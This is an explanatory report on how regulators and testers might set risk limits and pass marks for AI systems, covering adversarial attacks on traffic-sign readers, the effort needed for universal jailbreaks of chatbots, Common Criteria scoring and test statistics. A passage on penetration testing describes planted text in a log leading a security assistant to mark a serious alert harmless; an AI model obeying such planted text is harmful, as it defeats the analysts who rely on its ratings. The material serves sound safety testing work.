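Analysts can also use a network to work backwards from an outcome to its causes. If AI writes 30 per cent of the phishing messages that reach people (an invented figure), and people click on 54 per cent of those and 12 per cent of the rest, the chance that AI wrote a clicked message is (0.3 × 0.54) ÷ (0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12), or about 66 per cent. Analysts can vary one input at a time to find out which matters most, as in the table for the detector.

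Networks can use ranges instead of single estimates, which would also help with the sign reader. Suppose the chance that a misreading causes an unsafe speed lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent, with each tenfold step equally likely. A regulator who wants to be 95 per cent sure of staying within the injury limit would need a pass mark of about 99.94 per cent, almost as strict as if the chance were known to be 10 per cent. This gives the manufacturer a reason to measure the chance, since better data would probably lower the mark.

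Jackson and colleagues argue that these networks suit fields with little data, and cite their use for ship collisions and chemical accidents, but they acknowledge several weaknesses. Analysts often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Reports from security companies are a major source of figures, but these companies may overstate threats to sell products. Experts disagree about how severe the newer threats are. Nobody can check the network as a whole against data, because no dataset of intolerable outcomes exists.

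The most serious gap is in the middle of the chain. Developers test how well a model writes malicious code or solves hacking puzzles, but according to Jackson and colleagues there is no standard method for turning the results into probabilities. A score of 70 per cent on the puzzles can't go into the network until somebody decides how much a model with that score changes the chance of a successful attack. This gap exists even in cybercrime, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it has better data than most other areas of AI risk.

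### Why a risk limit should inform the decision without making it

Koessler and colleagues start from this unreliability. They distinguish two kinds of limit for the most capable general-purpose models. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might allow a model to add no more than a stated amount to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which further safeguards become necessary. Ability is easier to test, but it is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society is prepared.

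Koessler and colleagues recommend setting risk thresholds first and using them to help choose capability thresholds, which then guide most decisions. The derivation has the same structure as the sign reader's. A company or regulator fixes the tolerable risk, maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Koessler and colleagues would also take into account expert judgement and general principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of protection. A company might keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate.

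Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern harm, which is what the public cares about. Limits on abilities that are set without reference to risk may cover the wrong abilities, or may allow far more danger in one area than in another. Deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons can be measured in the same unit, so a regulator can apply the same limit to both. They concede that companies could get much of this benefit by estimating the risks without setting a limit. A risk limit also obliges companies to act on the estimate, and leaves them free to find better or cheaper safeguards as the technology changes.

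Fixing the limit in advance also stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company may then be tempted to skew the risk estimate instead, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. A manufacturer whose sign reader scores 97 per cent could meet the injury limit by arguing that one misreading in 600 causes an unsafe speed, instead of one in 100, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. One way to limit this, Koessler and colleagues suggest, is to have separate assessors estimate different links in the chain that leads to harm. For a biological attack, one might estimate how far a model helps with the idea, another with acquiring the material and another with releasing it. An assessor who sees only one link would find it harder to skew the overall estimate.

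The first argument against risk thresholds is that the risks are hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and companies know their models while governments know more about the attackers. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that decisions could rely more on risk thresholds as estimates improved. According to the Berkeley paper, written a year and a half later, estimates had still not improved enough, even for cybercrime.

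A general-purpose model also has so many uses that its developer can't foresee all the consequences or reasonably be held responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem, since causing a harm isn't always enough to make someone liable for it. Regulators would have to state which harms count, and over what area and period. A 12-month period, for example, would leave out a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

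The numerical limit depends on these definitions. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, namely debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the three. Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would limit the absolute increase rather than the percentage increase, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the baseline for measuring the increase is unclear. If each company may count its competitors' models as part of the existing danger, every company can use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

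Other industries offer limited guidance on the right level of risk. Their regulators have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, copied limits from elsewhere or, rarely, weighed costs against benefits. Copying has produced some agreement on the acceptable risk to one person, often one in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from once in a million years, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to once in 100 billion years, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The strictest limit is 100,000 times lower than the loosest. Some of the difference reflects the activities, but much of it surely reflects how strongly each regulator wants to avoid a disaster.

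The Dutch nuclear limit builds such an aversion into a formula. An accident that kills 10 people is allowed at most once in 100,000 years. For an accident that kills 100, the limit is 100 times stricter, at once in 10 million years. A regulator who cared only about the average number of deaths would have made it 10 times stricter. Data on reactors can't show which of these is correct.

### Who may choose the limit

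Calculating a pass mark is a separate problem from deciding who is entitled to choose the tolerable level of harm. A company can calculate the pass mark correctly from a limit that the people exposed to the risk would reject. Even when a parliament sets the limit, there can be no known way to translate it into a test.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken over the choice of how much risk is acceptable. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, and their main subject is military AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should only quantify a risk, and society should decide how much of it to bear. They write that no society has made that decision for AI, so developers have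 set their own limits and described them in terms borrowed from safety engineering.

In established industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can only show that a system meets a limit on acceptable risk, so the limit has to be set separately. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set that limit. They also criticise promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". These promises give no number and do not define catastrophe. A buyer who knows safety cases from nuclear power or aviation may assume that an AI safety case is based on a comparable limit.

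Khlaaf and Myers West seem right to criticise the borrowed language, but their history is more doubtful. They say that the older limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation, but a few regulators arrived at the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft, partly by rough estimate. Starr himself went beyond measuring and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target 10,000 times lower. Experts have often proposed the number and public authorities have adopted it. It matters more that those authorities answered to elected governments and did not profit from a lax limit.

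Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limit, because other people bear the risk. In the meantime, they think companies should start writing down their own limits, because companies already accept some level of risk each time they release a model. Khlaaf and Myers West disagree. They fear that a company's limit will become the accepted one by default, and that companies will deploy models behind a "veneer of safety".

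Whether a company's provisional limit helps or hinders a public one probably depends on how much the company publishes. If it names a tolerable number of injuries and shows how it derived the pass mark from that number, critics can challenge each step, which they can't do with a promise to avoid "severe" harm. But publication doesn't give the people at risk a say. Jackson and colleagues, who call the definition of intolerable risk "a societal, not statistical, challenge", point out that most people don't choose to be exposed to AI-assisted crime. They can't opt out of it the way they could give up skiing, and public opinion may take years to force a change.

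If a public body set the limit, the manufacturer could still offset a stricter limit with a more favourable estimate. For the limit to work, the regulator must be able to check the estimates, and Koessler and colleagues think this may mean producing its own. That takes staff who understand the system about as well as the manufacturer does, and access to the manufacturer's data.

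## Choosing how strong the test attacks should be

The injury limit for the sign reader gives a pass mark for errors the system makes by itself. In a security test, an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors, so the score depends on the attack as much as on the system. The German sign reader scored 21 per cent against one attack at one strength. It would probably have read more signs correctly under a weaker attack, and might have read none under a stronger one.

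The attack parameters set this strength. For images, they include how the tester measures changes to the picture, the perturbation budget (the largest change the attack may make), and how many steps the attacking program may take to search for an effective change. They also include what the attacker knows and whether the attacker edits the image file or alters the object in front of the camera. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's goal. A vandal may be satisfied if a car misreads a stop sign in any way, while someone who wants a crash may need the car to read it as a 100 km/h limit, which is harder to achieve.

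### One budget, several attacks

A computer stores a picture as a list of brightness values, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. If *x* is the original picture and *x*′ the altered one, the attack stays within a budget ε when D(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance measure. Researchers often use one of these two:

- The maximum-change distance, written L∞, is the largest change to any single value.
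- The Euclidean distance, written L₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Take a grey picture of four pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Maximum change | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shift all four pixels by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shift all four pixels by 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Shift one pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first attack is within the budget when measured by maximum change, but its Euclidean distance is twice the budget. If every value shifts by the same amount, the Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the number of values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting all of them by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of 16.6, about 55 times the budget.

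The scale of the pixel values matters too. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and developers often convert these to a range from 0 to 1, or rescale them again before training. For the 32-by-32 picture, a budget of 0.3 could therefore mean any of these:

| Meaning of 0.3 | How far every value can move, in steps of the 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|
| Maximum change, values from 0 to 1 | 76 |
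| Maximum change, after dividing those values by 0.25 | 19 |
| Euclidean distance, values from 0 to 1 | 1.4 |
| Maximum change, values from 0 to 255 | 0.3, which rounding removes when the picture is saved |

Alagarswamy and colleagues published the attack strength in the German audit only as 0.3, without defining the number, so a second laboratory could not repeat the attack. They probably meant 0.3 in the sense given in the first row, because the paper they cite for PGD, their attack method, used it that way on handwritten digits.

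Small changes to an input can do so much damage because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a simple model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. If an attack changes all *n* values by ε, each in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01, *m* = 0.1 and 3,072 values, the total rises by about 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.06.

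A network can therefore cope well with noise and badly with an attack. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, two sign-reading networks scored at least 93.9 per cent for robustness to random noise. When the test could change each pixel separately within a set limit, one network was robust on only about half the pictures. The other was robust on almost none, although it was more accurate on ordinary pictures.

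### How well the attack searches

The budget limits how far an attack may change the input, and the number of steps affects how well the program searches within that limit. The earliest fast method took a single step. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), its designers built it for speed, and a later version that took many small steps produced better results. Too few steps may leave part of the budget unused. If each step changes a pixel's value by 0.01, twenty steps change it by at most 0.2, so a tester who reports a budget of 0.3 has overstated how far the attack could go.

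*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) runs the PGD attack with both 20 and 100 steps to check whether 20 are enough. If accuracy drops sharply between 20 and 100 steps, the search had not finished at 20. The paper takes its main result from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

Running PGD for more steps does not help against defences that distort its calculation of which changes increase the error. The attack fails even though the damaging pictures still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can find them another way, for example by sending many pictures and watching the answers. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider standard attacks with default settings insufficient, and want testers to design attacks against the particular defence. They report that other researchers quickly showed most published defences to be faulty. So a defence may survive a test only because the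 tester lacked the skill to break it, and a list of attack parameters does not record that skill.

Carlini and colleagues follow a rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except a small secret, such as a key. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, also assumes full knowledge. The assumption suits cars, since anyone who buys one owns a copy of its sign reader and can study it for months.

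### Where the customary budgets came from

Researchers chose the early budgets for reasons that applied only to particular pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 for photographs because, after their network had converted the pixel values, it corresponded to the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A classifier's answer should not depend on a difference that a camera would discard.

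For handwritten digits they used 0.25, about 36 times as much. They justified this by pointing out that each pixel is nearly black or nearly white and in effect records "ink" or "no ink". Even a budget of 0.3 can only raise black to 0.3 and lower white to 0.7, which leaves the digit readable.

The argument does not work for a dim photograph of a road sign. Suppose the figure has a brightness of 0.3 and the background 0.8. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can turn both the same grey, 0.55, and erase the figure. A person could not read that sign either, so misreading it does not show a particular weakness in the network. *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a similar effect in small pictures of clothing, where a budget of 0.3 adds so much noise that people struggle to classify them.

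Later researchers mostly copied the numbers. Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) and found 27, each cited more than 100 times, that used distances from this family. Half of the 27 used them because other papers did. A fifth assumed without evidence that the distances match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

Using customary budgets can be reasonable in research. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* does so because its results are highly sensitive to the size of the change an attack makes, and a fair comparison of methods needs the same budget for all. An arbitrary budget is good enough for comparing methods, but not for setting an absolute limit.

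Customary attack budgets also vary with the image dataset. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) measures attack strength as the sum of all changes to an image. It uses budgets of 2 and 4 for one set of small images, 10 and 20 for larger photographs, and other values, up to 255, for networks trained to resist attacks. It treats some of these budgets as specific to one network and does not pool their results.

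*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against attack budget, because a comparison at one budget or one number of steps cannot fully show how a network performs. If network A scores 80 per cent at a small budget and 30 per cent at a larger one, while network B scores 70 and 50, which network is better depends on the attacker's budget. A curve gives a regulator more information, but somebody still has to decide what accuracy to require and at what budget.

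### What people notice

People often defend small budgets by saying they limit the attacker to changes nobody would notice. Sen and colleagues tested whether pixel distances can capture how noticeable a change is. Participants looked at a picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. The researchers kept the results of the 42 people who passed attention checks.

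One comparison used two changes to the cat picture, each altering 288 red values by equal amounts. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 62 on the 0 to 255 scale when the altered values were scattered at random, and at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Every distance in the family gives the two changes the same size at the same strength, so none can explain the difference. The size of the altered area also mattered, with a median of 35 for a small rectangle and 12 for a large square.

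Movement worsens the mismatch between the measured distance and what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation can produce a large distance even though people hardly see it. If a black bar on a white sign moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edges switch between 0 and 1, the largest change possible. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the altered pictures closest to an original, including pictures of traffic signs. Their ranking differed from the ranking by the sum of pixel changes.

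Researchers have tried to learn a better distance measure from data. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used a neural network to compare pictures, and the distances it produced correlated strongly (0.94) with how easily people spotted the changes. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes too small for people to see can reverse the results of such networks. If a regulator wrote a learned distance into a standard, the network used to measure attacks could itself be attacked.

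Even a perfect measure of what people notice would be the wrong basis for setting attack strength for a road sign, because nobody inspects the camera's pictures before the car acts on them. Drivers pass signs with dirt, graffiti and stickers every day without concern. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) concludes that the security case for rules limiting attackers to small changes is much weaker than the case for other possible rules, and suggests presenting work on small changes as machine learning research instead.

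Carlini and colleagues agree that the rules fit real threats badly, but defend them as a minimum because they think a network that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. They also think attacks are useful for testing systems that are unlikely to be attacked, such as self-driving cars, which they doubt many people have a financial motive to crash. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure, while an attacking program searches for it. A limit on pixel changes is reasonable when testing for such rare failures, provided that it is small enough for the right answer to stay clear. However, passing a test with that limit is weak evidence that a sign reader can withstand vandals.

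### Stickers and projectors

A white sticker on a black figure changes some pixels from 0 to 1 and leaves most others unchanged. A maximum-change budget of 0.3 per pixel excludes this attack, even though it is easy to carry out, but allows one that alters every pixel of the image by up to 0.3 inside the car's computer.

Attacks on real signs need their own parameters, such as the sticker's size, position and colours, and the distances and angles from which it must work. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) first chooses which area of the sign to alter and then works out what to put there, producing alterations that look like graffiti or dirt. *Robustness testing of AI systems* varied the position, size and angle of a single ordinary sticker and found very low robustness in both its networks.

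These quantities have units, so a regulator could survey the stickers found on signs in a city and require a sign-reading system to cope with any sticker that covers up to, say, 5 per cent of a sign's surface. The survey would not show where an attacker would put a sticker, so the tester should search for the worst position for stickers up to that size.

The strength of a test also depends on which conditions the tester combines. In the same study, networks were robust to small shifts in position on 94.7 per cent of pictures and to changes in size on 93.0 per cent, but to both together on only 85.5 per cent. A sticker test may therefore be too easy if the camera is straight in front of the sign in good light.

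BSI describes attackers who project a traffic sign onto a building or show one on an electronic billboard, without altering any real sign. The classifier reads the image correctly, and the error is treating it as a real sign. No perturbation budget covers this attack. BSI expects the system to use the surroundings to recognise the deception, so a test would have to cover the whole car instead of the classifier alone.

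### Attempts and hours instead of pixels

Messages to a chatbot have no useful equivalent of pixel distance, because adding one "not" can reverse a message's meaning, while a complete rewrite may leave it unchanged. Testers can instead measure the attacker's effort by the attempts, hours of expert work, money or access the attack requires.

Attempts are the easiest to count. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1 per cent:

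| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A developer who reports only that a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of attacks has given an incomplete result, because the risk also depends on how many times an attacker tries. To keep the chance of success below 1 per cent for someone who tries 1,000 times, the safeguard has to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000.

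Real attempts are seldom independent. If the 0.1 per cent is an average over many different requests, the model may always answer one request in a thousand and never answer the others. Someone who wants one of the others answered will fail however often they ask. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts. The developer can also limit *n*. If it closes an account after 20 suspicious messages, each account gives the attacker about a 2 per cent chance of success, and 1,000 attempts require 50 accounts. Testers should therefore report whether such limits were switched on.

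Measuring attack strength by expert time partly accounts for learning, because skilled testers adapt as they work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal attacks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. In December 2025 it reported that its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. In 2026 it reported that a universal attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse had taken six hours to develop.

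These figures show that safeguards can improve a great deal, but that a skilled team can still defeat strong ones within a working day. They are hard to turn into a limit because each describes what one team achieved, and another team might have needed two hours or twenty. The tester's deadline works like a perturbation budget, since a model that takes seven hours to break passes a five-hour test and fails a ten-hour one. If a program can search for attacks automatically, expert hours become a much less meaningful measure, and the number of attempts and the cost of computing are better ones.

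The hours also measure only the effort needed to find an attack. At an illustrative rate of £100 an hour, seven hours cost £700. If the finder shares the method with 1,000 people and it still works for them, the cost per person falls to 70 pence.

### Scoring effort under the Common Criteria

Security certifiers have long combined several kinds of effort in one score. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, rate the "attack potential" that an attack requires. In the general version of the scheme, evaluators give points for five factors:

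| Factor | Fewest points | In between | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-built kinds: 9 |

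Evaluators add the points and convert the total to a level of attack potential. Up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and anything more is beyond High. The easiest successful attack determines the product's rating. Suppose that attack takes an expert (6 points) three weeks (4), with sensitive design documents (7) and specialised equipment (4), on a card that anyone can buy (0). The total is 21, so the attack requires High potential, and the product counts as resistant to attackers with Moderate potential.

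Scored in the same way, a universal attack on a chatbot gets 6 points, which is too low for the product to get any rating. The attack takes an expert (6) less than a day (0), with public knowledge, unlimited access and an ordinary computer (all 0). The second model's fortyfold improvement, from ten minutes to seven hours, would not change the score because both times count as less than a day. To reach even 10 points, the safeguards would have to delay an expert for more than two weeks.

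Certifiers have already adapted the scheme for smart cards, and they could also add finer steps for time. The ease of copying attacks is a harder problem. Once someone publishes an attack on a chatbot, a layman can paste it in within a minute, and the score drops from 6 to 0, whereas a published attack on a chip may still need a laboratory each time. A chatbot's score could therefore be out of date within a week of certification, although Common Criteria certificates typically last five years.

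A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a published attack the same day, whereas a smart card maker cannot reach a card in somebody's wallet. The developer loses this advantage if it releases the model for others to download. For hosted models, a certifier could rate how quickly the developer finds and blocks new attacks, alongside a dated score for the attacks known so far. The five factors and the rule about the easiest attack seem worth keeping, but the existing points and levels do not fit AI models.

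### Testing for a failed purpose

The certifier must also define a successful attack. In penetration testing, a company hires people to break into its systems, and an attack usually counts as successful if they gain control of a resource, for example by stealing a password or changing a database. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this definition misses attacks that make the system do what the attacker wants while leaving every resource intact. It proposes counting an attack as successful if a realistic attacker can make the AI's behaviour violate an objective the system is meant to serve.

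Their example is an assistant that helps a company's security staff to sort alerts. An intruder plants text in a web page or a log entry that the assistant will later read. If the assistant treats the text as an instruction and marks a serious alert as harmless, the intruder has won without breaking into anything. A test would go through six steps:

1. The testers state the objective, for example that nobody may downgrade or close a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation.
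2. They identify the behaviour that affects it, such as the assistant's summaries and severity ratings.
3. They list the ways in which the assumed attacker could influence that behaviour. An outsider without a password can plant text but cannot alter the model.
4. They define failure in advance, for example as a rating below the level at which staff take over.
5. They process the same alert with and without the planted text, and repeat this many times.
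6. They report the whole chain, from the attacker's access to the failed objective, with the number of trials and the success rate.

For the sign reader, such a test would check whether somebody at the roadside could make the car drive at an unsafe speed, rather than how many pixels changed. It would cover both stickers and projectors, and would not count a misreading that the rest of the car corrects. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also separate successful attacks from ordinary mistakes. They count a wrong summary as a successful attack only if an attacker caused it by a feasible route and it defeated the objective.

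The proposal is a framework with an imagined example, so there are no results yet on how well it works. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are partly value judgements and hard to specify. An objective such as "no downgrade without confirmation" is easy to check in a log, but judging whether a system met "give safe medical advice" leads to all the same disagreements between raters.

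They also leave open how often an attack must work to count, suggesting only that a moderate success rate may be serious if the consequences are severe. Suppose the planted text succeeds in 3 of every 100 trials. An intruder who needs to hide one particular alert has a 3 per cent chance, but one who can try 100 break-ins and needs only one to go unnoticed has a 95 per cent chance if the attempts are independent. Whoever writes the objective therefore has to say how many incidents it must hold for.

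## How many tests a verdict needs

If planted text fools a security assistant in 3 of 100 trials, it might fool the assistant once or six times in the next hundred. Any test score comes from a limited number of trials, so it depends partly on luck. Before comparing a score with a pass mark, a tester has to work out how much luck could have affected it.

### The rule of three

The easiest case to calculate is a test with no failures. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently.

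1. The chance that the system handles one input correctly is 1 − *p*.
2. The chance that it handles all *n* correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a system passes *n* tests with no failures, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, because a system with a higher rate would pass all *n* tests less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

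If a system passes a thousand test prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. For a chatbot that answers ten million requests a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a thousand prompts are too few to show that.

Each failure during the test raises the bound:

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
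|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ *n* | 10,500 |

Such a test can check many pass marks. The invented injury limit for the sign reader allowed it to misread 0.5 per cent of signs, and 600 signs without an error would be enough to show that it meets this pass mark. At 20 signs an hour, this takes 30 hours of driving. Testing the injury limit directly (one serious injury in 10 million hours) would take 30 million hours without one. Deriving a pass mark thus replaces an untestable limit with one that a small team can test in a week, but the verdict then depends on the estimates that connect misread signs with injuries.

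### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

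One possible short cut is to extrapolate from the failure rate during testing, which falls as programmers repair each bug. In one experimental program, the rate per input dropped from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. According to a curve fitted to these rates, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough for the flight system. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

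Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the short cut fails. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain cause failures less often and take longer to find. In the military-style command system they analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

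Their main argument concerns how much anyone can learn from a clean run. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no relevant knowledge beforehand, who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for a billion hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving another billion. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving the next million is about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and is then confident that it will survive a million must have been nearly as confident before the test.

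The developer's methods are the usual candidate for a source of that prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to those methods. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh product falls short, which is far too high for a system that must almost never fail. They add that software developers have rarely kept records of how their methods performed.

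Building two versions of the software and comparing their answers helps less than it might seem, because some inputs are hard for any version. If each version fails on 1 per cent of inputs and the failures are independent, both fail together on one input in 10,000. Suppose instead that all failures occur on the hardest 2 per cent of inputs, where each version is wrong half the time, independently of the other. Each still fails on 1 per cent of inputs overall, but both fail together on 0.5 per cent, or 50 times as often.

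The usual figures for driving come from Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety*, which starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating the rate itself to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

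The required distance depends on how sure the regulator wants to be. Kalra and Paddock report that carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. At 99 per cent confidence, it rises to about 420 million. The distance depends even more on the kind of harm. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so around four million miles without an injury would be enough.

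Computers can greatly shorten some of these tests, because the evidence depends on the number of decisions tested, not the hours spent testing. Butler and Finelli's flight system makes at least ten decisions a second, but they calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, testing to even the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. A chatbot is closer to the second system, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at the same time.

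Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test harness works and whether the results are judged correctly. To show that a chatbot gives fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs 30,000 conversations without a harmful answer. These are easy to generate, but if a judge model wrongly flags one in 1,000, people would have to read about 30 flagged conversations and agree that every flag was a mistake.

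Littlewood and Strigini also object when engineers cite them as saying that testing is useless beyond a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the budget and what people know about similar systems. When a requirement is beyond the limit, they see three honest options: deploy the system with limited confidence, don't deploy it, or set a weaker requirement for its first years. They consider the last a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should present as a technical finding.

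In practice, aviation has chosen something like the last course. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, use Airbus data to show that each new generation of airliners began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the one it replaced, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. They expect automated cars may follow the same path and want authorities to collect reports of accidents and near misses, as aviation authorities do, so that manufacturers can fix faults quickly. This works for failures that people notice, such as a car braking late, which leaves a record, but a chatbot that gives a patient slightly wrong advice may leave no record of the error.

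### False passes and false fails

Most pass marks are less extreme than one in a billion, and for these the usual problem is a score close to the mark. A false pass means passing a system whose true performance is below the mark, and a false fail is the opposite mistake. Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 100 pictures and passes it if it gets more than 90 right. A classifier with a true accuracy of 88 per cent would pass 23 per cent of the time.

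The remedy is to require a score somewhat above the pass mark. The testing company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz have developed a scheme for certifying AI systems that works this way. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that scores 94 per cent against a pass mark of 90. With 100 test pictures, a classifier whose true accuracy was only 90 per cent would do at least that well 11.7 per cent of the time. The scheme allows a 5 per cent risk of a false pass, so the classifier fails. With 200 pictures the risk falls to 3.2 per cent, and the same score passes.

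The size of the margin, and the manufacturer's risk of an unfair verdict, both shrink as the number of pictures grows:

| Test pictures | Score needed to pass | Chance that a classifier with a true accuracy of 94% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 28% |
| 200 | 94% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 91.6% | 99.9% |

With 100 pictures, the test fails an adequate classifier almost three times out of four. A manufacturer would rather pay for 1,000 pictures than accept those odds, which is a good reason to let the margin protect the public and leave the manufacturer to pay for a larger test. The 5 per cent level is a convention, and Schweighofer and colleagues allow a stricter one for critical requirements, depending on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to accept, although most of that risk falls on other people.

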